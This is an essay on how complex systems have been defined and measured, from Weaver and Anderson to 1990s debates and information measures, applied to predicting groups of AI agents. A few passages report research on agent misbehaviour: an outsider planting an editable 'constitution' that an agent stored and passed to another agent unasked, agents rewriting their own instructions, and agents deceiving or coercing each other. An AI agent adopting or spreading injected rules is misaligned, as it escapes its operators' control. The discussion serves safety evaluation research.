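# Complex systems of many interacting agents, and what they imply for predicting groups of AI agents

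## What is meant by a system of many interacting parts?

Researchers usually define a complex system as a system of many interacting parts. The behaviour of the whole does not follow in any obvious way from the behaviour of the individual parts. Standard examples are magnets, ecosystems, insect colonies, road traffic, the brain and the stock market, which otherwise have little in common. In *Complex Systems*, a survey of the field, the physicist Newman (2011) acknowledged that no precise technical definition exists, though most researchers would probably accept something close to the one above. Writers who tried to make the definition more precise in the 1990s produced rival versions but shared a basic vocabulary.

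### Components, states and interactions

A *system* is any set of things that someone chooses to study together, and its *components*, or parts, are the units in that set. The choice of unit depends on the purpose of the study. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) noted that an astronomer may treat a whole galaxy as one unit, while a nuclear physicist treats a single atom as a complex system. He added that scientists routinely treat complex things as single units, and that this usually works if they are careful.

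The *state* of a component is the information about it, at a given moment, that affects what it does next. For a car on a motorway, this is mostly its position and speed. Two components *interact* when the state or action of one changes that of the other, as when a driver brakes because the car ahead has slowed. Such interactions can make a tailback travel backwards along the road even though every car moves forward, because each driver in turn brakes for the one in front. Newman's survey also describes a jamming transition, in which speeds drop suddenly once the density of cars passes a critical point. Watching one driver on an empty road would not reveal that critical density.

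According to Newman, specifying such a system means saying first who interacts with whom, and then how the components behave and affect one another. The usual way to record who interacts with whom is a *network*, a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between them. In an earlier review, *The structure and function of complex networks*, Newman defined the *degree* of a vertex as the number of edges attached to it. If at most one edge runs between any two vertices, the degree is the number of contacts a component has. If edges run one way only, each vertex has two degrees, one for incoming edges and one for outgoing. For example, if thousands of people read an account but its owner reads no one else's, the account has a large degree in one direction and zero in the other.

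*Feedback* occurs when a chain of interactions leads back to where it began. For example, a trader buys a share, the price rises, the rise draws in other buyers, and the first trader sees the higher price and buys again. This feedback amplifies the original change. Feedback can also dampen a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room.

*Agent* is the word most likely to cause confusion. Newman uses it for any interacting part. In AI it usually means a program that acts towards a goal, and since about 2023 mostly a *language-model agent*, in which a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) chooses the actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines a language-model agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the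 result and plans again. Surrounding software runs the loop and supplies the tools, files and memory.

The state of a language-model agent is therefore larger than that of a car. It includes the text in the model's context and whatever the agent has saved. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own computer and let it edit every file in its workspace, including the files that held its operating instructions. So a message from another agent could change both what the agent did next and the rules it followed from then on.

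### Two levels of description

A *microscopic* description concerns the single components, whatever their size, and a *macroscopic* one concerns the system as a whole. Kinney, in *What Is a Complex System?*, a review of the 2020 book of that name by James Ladyman and Karoline Wiesner, repeats the book's example of a gas in a box. A full account of the particles would need something like 10^23 variables. A workable description of the gas needs three. (Pressure, volume and temperature are the familiar ones, for a fixed amount of gas.)

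For a thin gas, the step from one description to the other takes only a few lines. Take a cubic box of side L that holds N molecules, each of mass m. A molecule that moves at speed v towards one wall bounces off, crosses to the far wall and comes back after a time 2L/v. Each bounce gives the wall a push of 2mv. Dividing the push by the time gives an average force of mv²/L from that molecule. Adding up the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives the pressure:

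P = N m ⟨v²⟩ / V

where V is the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over all the molecules. The positions have dropped out, and so have the individual speeds. What made this easy is that the molecules of a thin gas hardly affect one another, so that their pushes simply add.

*Emergence* is the appearance of behaviour in a whole system that is not evident from its individual parts. A gas has a pressure, although no single molecule does, and a flock of birds turns as a unit without any bird having a plan for the turn. Newman reports that biologists and physicists believe each animal copies the movements of its near neighbours while keeping a safe distance. Models built on such rules produce flocks, and in one of them a large group finds its way although only a few members know where they are going. Pressure and flocking are both emergent in this loose sense, although pressure is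 the summed effect of many molecules and flocking depends on animals responding to one another. Authors differ on how much more the term should mean.

### From Weaver to Santa Fe

The modern study of complex systems starts roughly with the distinction between parts whose effects add up and parts that respond to one another. Weaver (1948), a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, explained it with billiard balls in his essay *Science and Complexity*. Nineteenth-century mechanics predicts the path of one ball very well and, with effort, the paths of two or three, but ten or fifteen balls take too much work to be practical. With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem surprisingly gets easier again. Nobody can trace a particular ball, but statistics can give the average number of balls that hit a stretch of rail each second, or the average distance a ball rolls between collisions.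 Weaver called this kind of problem *disorganized complexity*.

The method has a condition, and Weaver was careful to state it. The balls must move helter-skelter. If someone sets them in a row and starts them all on exactly parallel paths, they never collide with each other and the statistics fail, although the balls and the laws of motion are the same as before. Where the condition does hold, the averages can work without any theory of the parts. A life insurance company knows nothing about when a given customer will die and stays solvent anyway. (It would be in trouble if its customers started to die together, which is the parallel paths again.)

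Weaver thought science had barely touched the large middle region between a few balls and millions of them. He called the problems in this region *organized complexity*. They involve a sizable number of factors, all interrelated in an organized way. His examples included the price of wheat and the behaviour of a labour union. He thought science would have to learn to handle such problems within fifty years, and he hoped that electronic computers and mixed teams of specialists, like those that had planned wartime convoys, would make this possible.

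Simon explicitly discussed organized complexity. He declined to define a complex system formally but roughly described it as a large number of parts that interact "in a nonsimple way". In such a system, the whole is more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that its properties are hard to work out, even from the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. Simon wrote that someone can believe the parts determine everything about the whole and still be a holist in practice.

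Simon's own contribution was to ask what makes the job easier. His answer was hierarchy, in which systems are built from subsystems that are themselves built from subsystems. He illustrated its advantage with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds in stable blocks of ten, while the other builds straight through and has the unfinished watch fall apart at every interruption. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon did not take this number seriously as an estimate for evolution, but he still thought that the complex things that exist will tend to be made of blocks. This also matters for prediction, because an observer can study a block nearly on its own if it interacts only weakly with the rest.

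In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) made the case more sharply. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. His first example was ammonia, whose molecule is a small pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. The laws that govern it favour neither the pyramid nor its inverse, and the molecule flips between them about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms made by a living thing never flips.

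The same laws apply throughout this series, but a chemist who extrapolated from ammonia to sugar would get sugar wrong. Anderson called what happens *broken symmetry*, meaning that a large system settles into one of several states that the underlying laws treat as equal. His other main example was superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain it for thirty years before anyone did. This is strong evidence that deriving the whole from the parts can be very hard, but weaker evidence that it is ever impossible, since they did eventually explain it. Anderson was also cautious about extending the argument beyond physics. He allowed that the only useful parallel between molecules and cultures might be that both are far easier to take apart than to predict from their pieces.

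These ideas had no shared institution until the 1980s. According to *Conception to birth*, German's account for the Santa Fe Institute, the chemist George Cowan began gathering senior colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1982 for weekly talks about a new kind of institute. Pines (1988), in *Original Foreword to the 1988 edition of Emerging Syntheses in Science*, dates the two founding workshops to 5–6 October and 10–11 November 1984. About 60 people received invitations. The institute was briefly called the Rio Grande Institute because a treatment centre for recovering alcoholics was already using the name the founders wanted, the Santa Fe Institute.

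It is less clear whether they knew they were founding a science of complexity. Kinney writes that the word does not appear in the initial notes of the meetings. Wolfram, the youngest participant, recalls in his memoir *My Part in an Origin Story* that it came up constantly, and he quotes the phrase "highly complex, interactive systems" from an invitation. He also takes some credit for proposing "complex systems theory" as the institute's focus. He had been experimenting with cellular automata, simple programs in which each cell of a grid updates according to the cells near it, and had found that very simple rules could produce very complicated behaviour. Wolfram was writing 35 years later, so the invitation is stronger evidence than his recollections. The meetings' contribution was mostly institutional, in that people from physics, biology and the social sciences began to treat their separate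 problems as one subject.

### What the parts reveal about the whole

Throughout this history, people have asked what we know about the whole if we know how each part behaves.

The words "how each part behaves" could mean two things. An *isolated test* measures how a part behaves alone, like the driver on the empty road. A *test in context* measures how it behaves under the conditions that the other parts would create for it, which for the driver means dense traffic. Ladyman and Wiesner, quoted by Kinney, hold that a whole never exceeds the sum of its parts once the interactions are included. If they are right, the practical problem is to find out which measurements capture the interactions and how many are needed.

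This has become a pressing matter for AI because, as Shapira and colleagues note, most safety evaluations still test single agents while deployments of many agents become more common. They cite Moltbook, a social platform only for AI agents, which registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. Registered agents are not necessarily active, so the figure is weak evidence. Reid and colleagues expect companies' agents to deal increasingly with those of customers, suppliers and strangers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) considers it plausible that exchanges between agents will outnumber all those that involve people before anyone understands how to make exchanges between agents go well.

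An incident in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues shows what testing an agent in isolation can miss. An outsider got an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a set of rules that the outsider could keep editing. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. A test of the second agent alone would have missed the problem unless it included that message from that sender. The study was a two-week exploration with a handful of agents, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

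*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe in isolation but unsafe together. It defines an agent as safe in isolation if it is safe on every input when it is the only agent in the system. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but it doesn't establish whether they are common among the agents people build.

Averages make gases and insurance claims predictable, but there is also reason to doubt that they will do the same for groups of AI agents. Anthropic reports that agents built on the same model tend to act alike in similar circumstances, where people would vary. A population of near-copies looks more like Weaver's row of balls on parallel paths than his table of balls moving helter-skelter. Mixing different models might help, but it multiplies the possible combinations. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) concludes that agents'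 abilities to persuade, deceive and coerce each other depend heavily on context and vary with the pairing of models, so a persuasion score for one model is incomplete unless it specifies the other model.

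## How did writers of the 1990s define a complex system?

By the end of the 1990s the study of complex systems had a famous institute and several popular books, but its researchers still had no agreed definition of a complex system. Much of the 2 April 1999 issue of *Science* was about the subject. Researchers in physics, chemistry, biology, climate science and economics each wrote about complexity in their own field, and several gave different explanations of what they took the word to mean.

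Writers of the 1990s did share a complaint about reductionism, the practice of explaining things by taking them apart. In an introduction that Talbott quotes in *The Lure of Complexity (Part 1)* (2001), the editors Gallagher and Appenzeller wrote that reductionism's shortfalls were becoming apparent. One of their examples was the habit of talking about a "gene for" intelligence, as if a gene that contributes to a trait determined it.

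Five cases make the definitions easier to compare: a gas in a box, a single pendulum that swings chaotically because a motor shakes its pivot, an airliner, a flock of birds and a market. Flocks and markets are standard examples, so a definition that excludes them has a serious problem. Few writers would want to include the pendulum, and many would also exclude the gas. Writers disagree about the airliner. *What is a Complex System, After All?* (Estrada, 2023) cites one paper that calls a modern aeroplane one of the clearest examples of a complex system and another that calls a Boeing jet complicated but not complex.

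### Many parts, and parts that adapt

In *Complexity and Climate*, the climate scientist Rind (1999) defined a complex system as literally one with multiple interactions between many different components. This is one of the shortest definitions in the *Science* issue. It is easy to check, but an airliner clearly meets it, and so does a box of air, which holds several kinds of molecule that constantly collide.

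Bar-Yam (1997), in *The Dynamics of Complex Systems*, had already required that a complex system have emergent behaviour as well as many components. By "emergent", Bar-Yam means that nobody can simply infer the system's behaviour from the behaviour of its components. Bar-Yam's examples of complex systems include governments, families, the brain, the weather, corporations and computers. The examples of simple systems are an oscillator, a pendulum, a spinning wheel and an orbiting planet.

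The planet is an odd entry, because the Earth has oceans, forests and governments on it. Bar-Yam's explanation is that none of this affects the orbit. The parts are complex and the behaviour of the whole is simple, which Bar-Yam calls *emergent simplicity*. So the same object can be simple or complex depending on which of its behaviours someone wants to describe. (The family is odd for another reason. It may have three members, which stretches the word "many".)

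Bar-Yam accepts that the pressure of a gas is emergent, but calls it only *locally* emergent, because a small sample taken away from the rest has the same pressure. The properties that interest Bar-Yam depend on the entire system. This distinction gives a reason not to count the gas as a complex system, but it doesn't rule out the airliner, at least if a computer counts as complex.

Other writers thought the essential feature was how the parts respond to the whole. The computer scientist John Holland called such systems *complex adaptive systems*. The term usually means complex systems whose components change their rules in response to experience. A trader who drops a strategy after losing money adapts in this sense, while a bird that follows the same spacing rule all its life does not.

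*From Complexity to Perplexity* (Horgan, 1995), a critical article in *Scientific American*, quotes a lecture in which Holland applied the term to economies, ecologies, immune systems, embryos, nervous systems and computer networks. Holland said the shared name signalled an "intuition" that general principles govern all of them, and hoped these principles would help with problems as different as trade balances, AIDS and computer viruses. The lecture claimed that these systems all adapt, which is plausible, and that they obey common laws, which doesn't follow from the first claim.

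The economist Brian Arthur gave a broader version in the *Science* issue. In *Complexity and the Economy* (1999), he wrote that all studies of complexity deal with multiple elements "adapting or reacting to the pattern these elements create". Their reactions change the pattern, and they then react to the new one. For example, if enough traders believe a forecast that a share will rise and buy it, the forecast partly determines the price they face the next day. Arthur contrasts this with the equilibria that economists had studied for two centuries, which are static patterns that give nobody a reason to change their behaviour.

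The words "or reacting" affect which systems count as complex. One of Arthur's examples is a spin glass, a disordered magnetic material in which each ion responds to the magnetism around it without learning anything. If reacting is enough, a flock is a complex system, but it is hard to say why a gas of colliding molecules is not. Requiring the parts to change their rules excludes the gas, but also any flock whose birds follow fixed rules. The Santa Fe Institute's online glossary entry *complex system* describes complex systems as "generally" capable of adapting and reserves Holland's term for those that are.

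Adaptation makes prediction harder because even an accurate measurement of a part's rules goes out of date when the part changes them. The agents in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues fit Holland's term literally, since they could rewrite their own instructions.

### Sensitivity and structure

Chemists cared about complexity for a different reason. Their field had traditionally approximated complex nonlinear processes by simpler linear ones, according to *Complexity in chemistry* (Whitesides and Ismagilov, 1999). In a linear process, the effect is proportional to the cause, whereas doubling the cause in a nonlinear process may increase the effect tenfold or not at all. The paper defines a system as complex if it meets any one of three conditions: small changes strongly affect how it develops, it has many independent interacting components, or it can develop along multiple pathways.

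The first condition describes *chaos*, in which small differences at the start lead to large differences in the result. Suppose that an error in the measured position of the pendulum doubles every second. An error of one millionth of the swing then grows to the size of the whole swing in about 20 seconds, since 2^20 is roughly a million. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten seconds. The pendulum meets this condition, so the "or" in the definition makes it a complex system even though it has only one moving part.

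A gas also counts as a complex system. A tiny change to one molecule's path soon changes the paths of many others, but the pressure stays the same, so a system as a whole can be insensitive to small changes even when its parts are sensitive to them. Weaver made the same point about billiard balls.

The physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff (1999) distinguished complexity from chaos in *Simple Lessons from Complexity*. For them, complexity means "structure with variations". A living organism is complex because it has many different working parts, each a variation on what the same genetic code can produce. A chaotic world is one in which we don't know what comes next. They think the world is both complex and chaotic. The climate is very complex, but winter reliably follows summer.

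By this definition, the pendulum is chaotic but not complex. A gas at rest has almost no structure, but the same molecules in a tornado have a lot. Structure therefore depends on what the molecules are doing and on who is observing them. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff remark that a fly caught in a tornado would be surprised to learn that it was part of a highly structured flow.

They also describe a simulation with simple parts. Particles sit on a hexagonal grid, and each has an arrow that points in one of six directions. At every step, each particle moves one place along its arrow. Wherever the arrows at a site cancel out, they all turn by 60 degrees. With thousands of particles, thousands of steps and a little averaging, the particles move like a fluid. They all follow the same two rules, so Rind's requirement of many *different* components looks too strict, at least if flowing fluids count as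 complex.

The "variations" in the definition include variations in size. Turbulent flows, the weather and stock markets all make sudden jumps, and big jumps are rarer than small ones. On the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, the probability of a jump of size x falls off as exp(−x²/2s²), where s is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical size. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff report that in chaotic and turbulent systems it often falls off more slowly, as exp(−x/s). For a jump of six standard deviations, they give a chance of about one in a billion on the bell curve and 0.0025 on the exponential. Their exponential is not scaled so that s is exactly its standard deviation. Correcting this lowers 0.0025 to about 0.0002, which is still some 100,000 times the bell-curve figure. Someone who watches such a system for a short time and fits a bell curve will badly underestimate how large its jumps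 can be.

This advice is useful, but it leaves the definition unclear. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff never say what counts as structure, and Estrada considers their phrase one of the more cryptic definitions. An airliner has structure, and its parts vary, but we can't tell whether it is complex in their sense.

### Order, disorder and difficulty

According to Horgan, the most widely promoted definition of the decade placed complexity at "the edge of chaos". On this view, nothing new can come out of a very orderly system such as a crystal, while a heated gas or a turbulent fluid is too formless. Complex systems, such as amoebas and bond traders, fall between these extremes. Popular accounts mostly credited the idea to Christopher Langton and Norman Packard, who experimented with cellular automata, the grid programs that Wolfram had also studied. They concluded that a program's capacity to store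 and process information peaks in a narrow range between highly repetitive and chaotic behaviour.

James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell, two other researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, did their own studies of cellular automata, and their results did not support this conclusion. They also questioned whether any drive towards greater computing capacity is important in the evolution of living things. Mitchell complained to Horgan that proponents kept responding by changing their definition, which she called "a moving target".

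One can still say loosely that complex systems are neither very regular nor very random. The stronger claim, that something special happens in a narrow zone between the two, is in doubt. Without that claim, "between order and disorder" is a very broad category. How ordered a system looks also depends on scale (a tornado looks disordered to a fly inside it), so an observer can place almost anything in the category by choosing the right scale.

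Weng, Bhalla and Iyengar (1999), biologists who study how cells process signals, gave a definition that depends on the observer. In *Complexity in Biological Signaling Systems*, they call a system complex if its design or function makes it difficult to understand and verify. The difficulty depends on factors such as the number of components and the intricacy of their connections. Of the five cases, the airliner fits this definition best. Whitesides and Ismagilov likewise allowed a second, more informal sense, in which a system is complex if someone judges it to be complicated and no exact description is available.

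But difficulty changes with what people know. Superconductivity baffled physicists for decades before they explained it. By this definition, their explanation made it less complex, although the metal itself had not changed. Similarly, Horgan noticed that researchers often used "interesting" as a synonym for "complex", and he asked which government agency would pay for a unified theory of interesting things.

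None of these authors worked through all five cases, so the entries below apply the wording of the definitions as it stands.

| What the definition requires | Gas | Chaotic pendulum | Airliner | Flock | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many interacting parts | Yes, unless its behaviour must also be hard to infer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parts that adapt to the pattern they create | No | No | No | Only if reacting is enough | Yes |
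| Sensitivity, many parts or many paths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Structure with variations | Not at rest | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| A state between order and disorder | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Difficulty for an observer | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Yes | Less than it used to be | Yes |

The chemists' definition fails because it excludes nothing. The edge-of-chaos definition classifies systems the way most people want, but it has the worst experimental record. The match with people's expectations probably arose because nobody measured how far a flock or a market is from the edge of chaos. People assumed these systems were there because they already thought of them as complex.

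### Doubts in the 1990s

Complaints about the word were common at the time. Horgan reports that Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had listed at least 31 definitions of complexity. Most relied on entropy, randomness or information, so they were ways of measuring complexity more than descriptions of a complex system.

A field can live with a vague central term. Kinney points out that biologists manage without an agreed definition of life. The sceptics were more bothered by the promise of a unified theory of complex systems. Simon told Horgan that most people who talk about such theories "have been infected with mathematics", and expected the idea of unification to fail. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, accused the field of looking for a "magic criterion" that doesn't exist. Anderson allowed that some principles, such as those of statistical mechanics, apply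 very widely, but warned against assuming that a principle which works at one level will work at all of them. His warning follows from his essay *More Is Different*, which the field had taken as a rallying cry and which argues that each level needs new laws.

Some of these critics were insiders. Anderson and the mathematical biologist Jack Cowan (not the chemist George Cowan) were on the Santa Fe Institute's board. Jack Cowan complained of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which a researcher sees a pattern on the screen, notices that it looks like something in nature, and at once treats the program as a model of it. Mitchell, a former student of Holland's, said she didn't even know what a unified theory would mean.

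The leading candidate for a general theory of complex systems was the physicist Per Bak's *self-organized criticality*. Bak's standard example is a pile of sand. As someone adds grains at the top, the pile builds up to a state in which the next grain may set off an avalanche of any size. Small avalanches are common and large ones rare, in proportions that follow a mathematical rule called a power law. Bak saw the same pattern in earthquakes, stock prices and the extinction of species, and concluded that one theory must explain them all.

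Sidney Nagel and others at the University of Chicago tested Bak's sandpile model with real sand. Their pile tended to alternate between standing still and collapsing in large avalanches, and did not follow the power law. Bak replied that other sandpile experiments had confirmed the model. Even if he was right about sand, this is weak evidence that the model explains everything else. Horgan observes that bell curves describe both intelligence scores and the apparent brightness of galaxies, and few scientists think that the two have a common cause. Crutchfield wanted explanations to include mechanisms as well as statistics.

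Horgan also attacked the reasoning behind much of the computer work, which was that since simple rules can produce complicated patterns in a computer, simple rules must lie behind many of the complicated patterns in the world. He thought that a paper by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues had refuted this by arguing that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. That overstates what they showed, because a model that nobody can prove may still have good evidence behind it. The reasoning fails because many different sets of rules can produce the same pattern, so nobody can tell from the pattern alone which rules made it. Anyone who infers the rules of a group's members from the group's behaviour faces the same problem.

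A magazine article can't easily show how widespread these doubts were, since a journalist picks the most quotable critics. Arthur told Horgan that journalists were responsible for 90 per cent of the exaggerated claims. Still, Goldenfeld and Kadanoff reached a similar conclusion four years later in a friendly setting. They wrote that there are apparently no general laws for complexity, because each complex system is different. Researchers can instead hope for lessons from one system that might, with some insight, apply to another. When the Santa Fe Institute was 18 years old, the University of Chicago Magazine reported that the institute's insistence on laws of complexity still annoyed many academics.

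### Later attempts to settle the question

Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2013) tried to sort out the definitions in *What is a Complex System?* They collected the features that scientists associate with complex systems and asked whether each is *necessary* (every complex system has it) and whether it is *sufficient* (everything that has it is a complex system).

Estrada goes through their verdicts one by one. Nonlinearity is neither necessary nor sufficient. Feedback is not sufficient. Large numbers of parts and interactions seem necessary without being sufficient, and the same goes for robustness and the lack of a central controller. Some kind of spontaneous order is necessary. Emergence is necessary in the sense that concerns what an observer can know or predict, but it isn't sufficient, since a gas has emergent properties and they did not count it as complex. (Elsewhere in the same paper,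 Estrada lists spontaneous order, robustness and lack of central control as *neither* necessary nor sufficient. This looks like a slip, because it contradicts his more detailed account.)

They eventually defined a complex system as many elements that interact in a disordered way and produce robust organization and memory. In the University of Bristol's *Using reason to define a complex system*, Ladyman illustrates this robustness with a flock whose order survives an encounter with a skyscraper, because the birds split to pass on either side and regroup behind it.

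In the published abstract, the three say that their conditions may not be jointly sufficient, so something could meet all of them and still not be complex. They narrowed one claim before publication. In a 2011 draft, they recommended a measure called statistical complexity as the best at capturing the notion of complexity. In the published version, they say it best captures the *order that complex systems produce*, which is only one aspect of such systems.

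Estrada thinks the definition fails anyway and offers a crystal as a counterexample. Many molecules start out as a disordered gas and form a crystal, which stays solid over a wide range of temperatures. If someone dissolves it and lets it form again, it takes the same shape. So it has many elements, disorder, robustness and memory, but hardly anyone would call it complex. The example only partly works, because taking the same shape twice is weak evidence of memory when the molecules would have taken that shape without any history. But it does show that "disorder" is ambiguous. The word could refer to how the parts interact now or to the state they started from, and the crystal is disordered only in the second sense.

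Ladyman and Wiesner returned to the question in their 2020 book, also called *What Is a Complex System?*. Kinney's review lists the book's ten features of complex systems. Four are foundational: a large number of parts, disorder and diversity, feedback, and being out of equilibrium. These give rise to the other six: spontaneous order, nonlinearity, robustness, nested structure, memory and adaptive behaviour. According to Kinney, the book treats a large number of parts, feedback, spontaneous order and robustness as necessary for a complex system. It treats disorder and diversity, nonlinearity and adaptive behaviour as neither necessary nor sufficient.

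If adaptive behaviour isn't necessary, Holland's systems are only one kind of complex system. The 2013 definition included "interacting in a disordered way", and Estrada quotes the paper as calling disorder a necessary condition. By 2020 two of the paper's three authors no longer required it, at least on Kinney's reading. The classification of a gas may also have changed. The book's examples of complex systems begin with matter and radiation, and that discussion includes a box of gas. Kinney worries that if matter and the universe count, then everything is either a complex system or a component of one.

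The book concludes that complex systems are those with emergent features, and that they form a natural kind, a category that exists in nature regardless of how scientists find it convenient to classify things. Kinney is not persuaded that the book shows this. He thinks "complex system" is probably a *cluster concept*, with clear examples such as a beehive but no set of conditions that covers every case. A short 2022 review on a University of York website describes the book's own approach as pragmatic, because it lists which features apply to which kinds of system without requiring all of them in every system. The cluster view fits the evidence better, because the lists of necessary features kept changing.

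Estrada himself tries to define complexity without a list. He takes from the philosopher Edgar Morin the idea that some interactions change the nature of the things that interact. He defines a system as complex if the identity of the whole depends on the parts and the identity of the parts also depends on the whole. His main example is a cat. Among other cats it belongs to a colony with its own social order, in a household it is a pet, and in the countryside it is a predator. Nobody can say which it is without knowing what system it belongs to. A spark plug, by contrast, has the same identity in an engine as in a box.

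A better example comes from an experiment on the sea slug *Aplysia*. Fredman and Jahan-Parwar identified neurons whose firing starts the slug's crawling movements. When they electrically silenced these neurons, touching a tentacle with salt no longer set off the movement. In Estrada's reading, such a neuron is a "command neuron" only as part of the circuit.

This proposal gives clear answers on most of the five cases. The airliner is complicated but not complex, because its parts keep their identities outside it. The gas isn't complex either, since an oxygen molecule is still an oxygen molecule when nitrogen surrounds it. A flock is complex because it turns its members into social animals. But these answers depend partly on how Estrada chooses to describe the parts. A cat is still a cat when it hunts, just as the oxygen is still oxygen, and one could equally say that a spark plug becomes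 an igniter only when someone fits it to an engine. The definition needs a rule for which descriptions of a part count as its identity, and he doesn't supply one.

His observation can be stated without the word "identity". Some parts behave much the same wherever they are put and others do not, and an experimenter can find out which by moving them. An experimenter can predict much of what a spark plug will do in an engine by testing it on a bench, but will learn little about what a cat will do to the local birds by testing it in a living room.

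### What the definitions share

Nearly all of these definitions describe several parts that affect one another, and a whole whose behaviour doesn't follow obviously from what each part does alone. The exceptions are the chemists' sensitivity condition, which a single pendulum can meet, and the definitions that rest on an observer's difficulty. The majority view was still common in 2023, when the editors of a physics journal each defined a complex system in an essay that Estrada quotes. Most of them mentioned interacting parts together with emergence or with behaviour that nobody could infer from the parts.

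Estrada objects that every system has properties its parts lack. For example, no part of an airliner can fly by itself. This is a fair objection to the slogan that the whole is more than the sum of its parts, but less so to Bar-Yam's wording, because engineers do infer how an airliner will fly from its parts and how they fit together. The difference between complicated and complex then depends on how hard the inference is, and none of these definitions specifies how hard it must be for a system to count as complex.

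Defining complexity this way also risks circular reasoning. If a complex system is by definition one whose behaviour nobody can simply infer from its parts, then calling a market complex only repeats that it is hard to predict, without explaining why. The same applies to a group of AI agents. The group certainly has many interacting parts, but that alone doesn't make it hard to predict, because a gas has them too and three variables are enough to describe it.

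## Can complexity be measured?

If complexity could be measured like mass, people could settle whether an airliner is complex by measuring it and comparing it with a flock of birds. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Seth Lloyd on Measuring Complexity*, the physicist Seth Lloyd recalls that his doctoral supervisor, Heinz Pagels, proposed such a measure in the mid-1980s. Pagels wanted it to work like Spock's handheld scanner, which one could point at something to get a number. Lloyd objected that complexity might just be whatever is hard to measure.

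Lloyd collected the 31 definitions that Horgan reported, and in *Measures of Complexity* (2001) he sorted such measures into three groups, based on whether they measure how hard a thing is to describe, how hard it is to create, or how organised it is. *A complexity perspective on fluid mechanics* (2022) still uses this grouping.

The same thing can score high on one measure of complexity and low on another. A page of random letters is hard to describe exactly, because the description has to be a full copy, but it is easy to produce and has no organisation. The first billion digits of pi take one line to describe but a lot of arithmetic to produce.

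The number of parts is a poor measure of complexity. *Concept and Definition of Complexity* (Standish, 2008) notes that a car has more parts than a bicycle, which fits our sense that it is more complex, but a pile of sand has more parts than either without being more complex. Counting only the different kinds of part solves the problem with sand, but it gives a shopping list the same score as a Shakespeare play, since both use the same 26 letters.

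### Why noise scores highest

Most of the serious attempts start from information. The engineer Claude Shannon wanted to know how many binary digits, or *bits*, it takes to transmit a message. His measure, the *Shannon entropy*, applies to anything with several possible outcomes:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x and the sum runs over all the outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because anyone can usually guess the result.

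Two strings of 16 digits show what happens when entropy serves as a measure of complexity:

A: 0101010101010101

B: 0110001011101001

String B looks like the result of tossing a coin. Both strings have eight 0s and eight 1s, so counting digits doesn't distinguish them. But entropy is a property of the source that produces a string, and the sources differ. Suppose A's source tosses a coin for the first digit and then alternates. It can produce only two strings, so its entropy is 1 bit. Sixteen coin tosses can produce 65,536 equally likely strings, so their entropy is 16 bits. Dividing by the length gives the *entropy rate*, which is 1 bit per digit for the coin and close to zero for A's source when the string is long.

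*Algorithmic complexity*, also called Kolmogorov complexity after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is a property of the string itself. It is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. For A, the program can be "print 01 eight times". For B, probably no program is shorter than "print 0110001011101001". With 16 digits, the difference in length is small and depends on the programming language. With a billion digits, the program for the alternating string is hardly any longer, but the program for the coin tosses has to contain about a billion digits.

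So both measures rate coin tosses as the most complex strings. The measures agree because a source's entropy is close to the average algorithmic complexity of its strings if the source is easy to describe, as the computer scientist Bennett (2012) points out in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*

Physical systems raise the same problem. Bar-Yam estimates that specifying the exact microscopic state of an ordinary material takes about 10 bits per atom, or roughly 10^24 bits for a handheld piece. A physical system's entropy is highest in equilibrium, when it has no large-scale structure and nothing visible changes. If entropy measured complexity, a gas in equilibrium would be more complex than a living organism made of the same atoms.

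A measure that gives the top score to systems with middling entropy would still give high scores to some systems that hardly anyone would call complex, although it fits the idea that complexity lies between order and disorder. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) gives the example of a box that contains a crystal and a gas, which together have intermediate entropy. A better measure has to separate the pattern from the noise rather than average the two.

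### Effective complexity and logical depth

A measure called *effective complexity* is meant to make this separation directly. *Effective Complexity* (Gell-Mann and Lloyd, 2004) describes it as the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities. To calculate it for a string, one first finds the set of all strings with the same regularities, of which the string is a typical member. The string's effective complexity is the algorithmic complexity of that set.

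The set for the coin tosses is all strings of 16 digits, and the set for the alternating string may contain only that string. Both sets can be described in a few words, so both strings count as simple. A high score requires many different regularities, as in a long text with grammar, characters and a plot.

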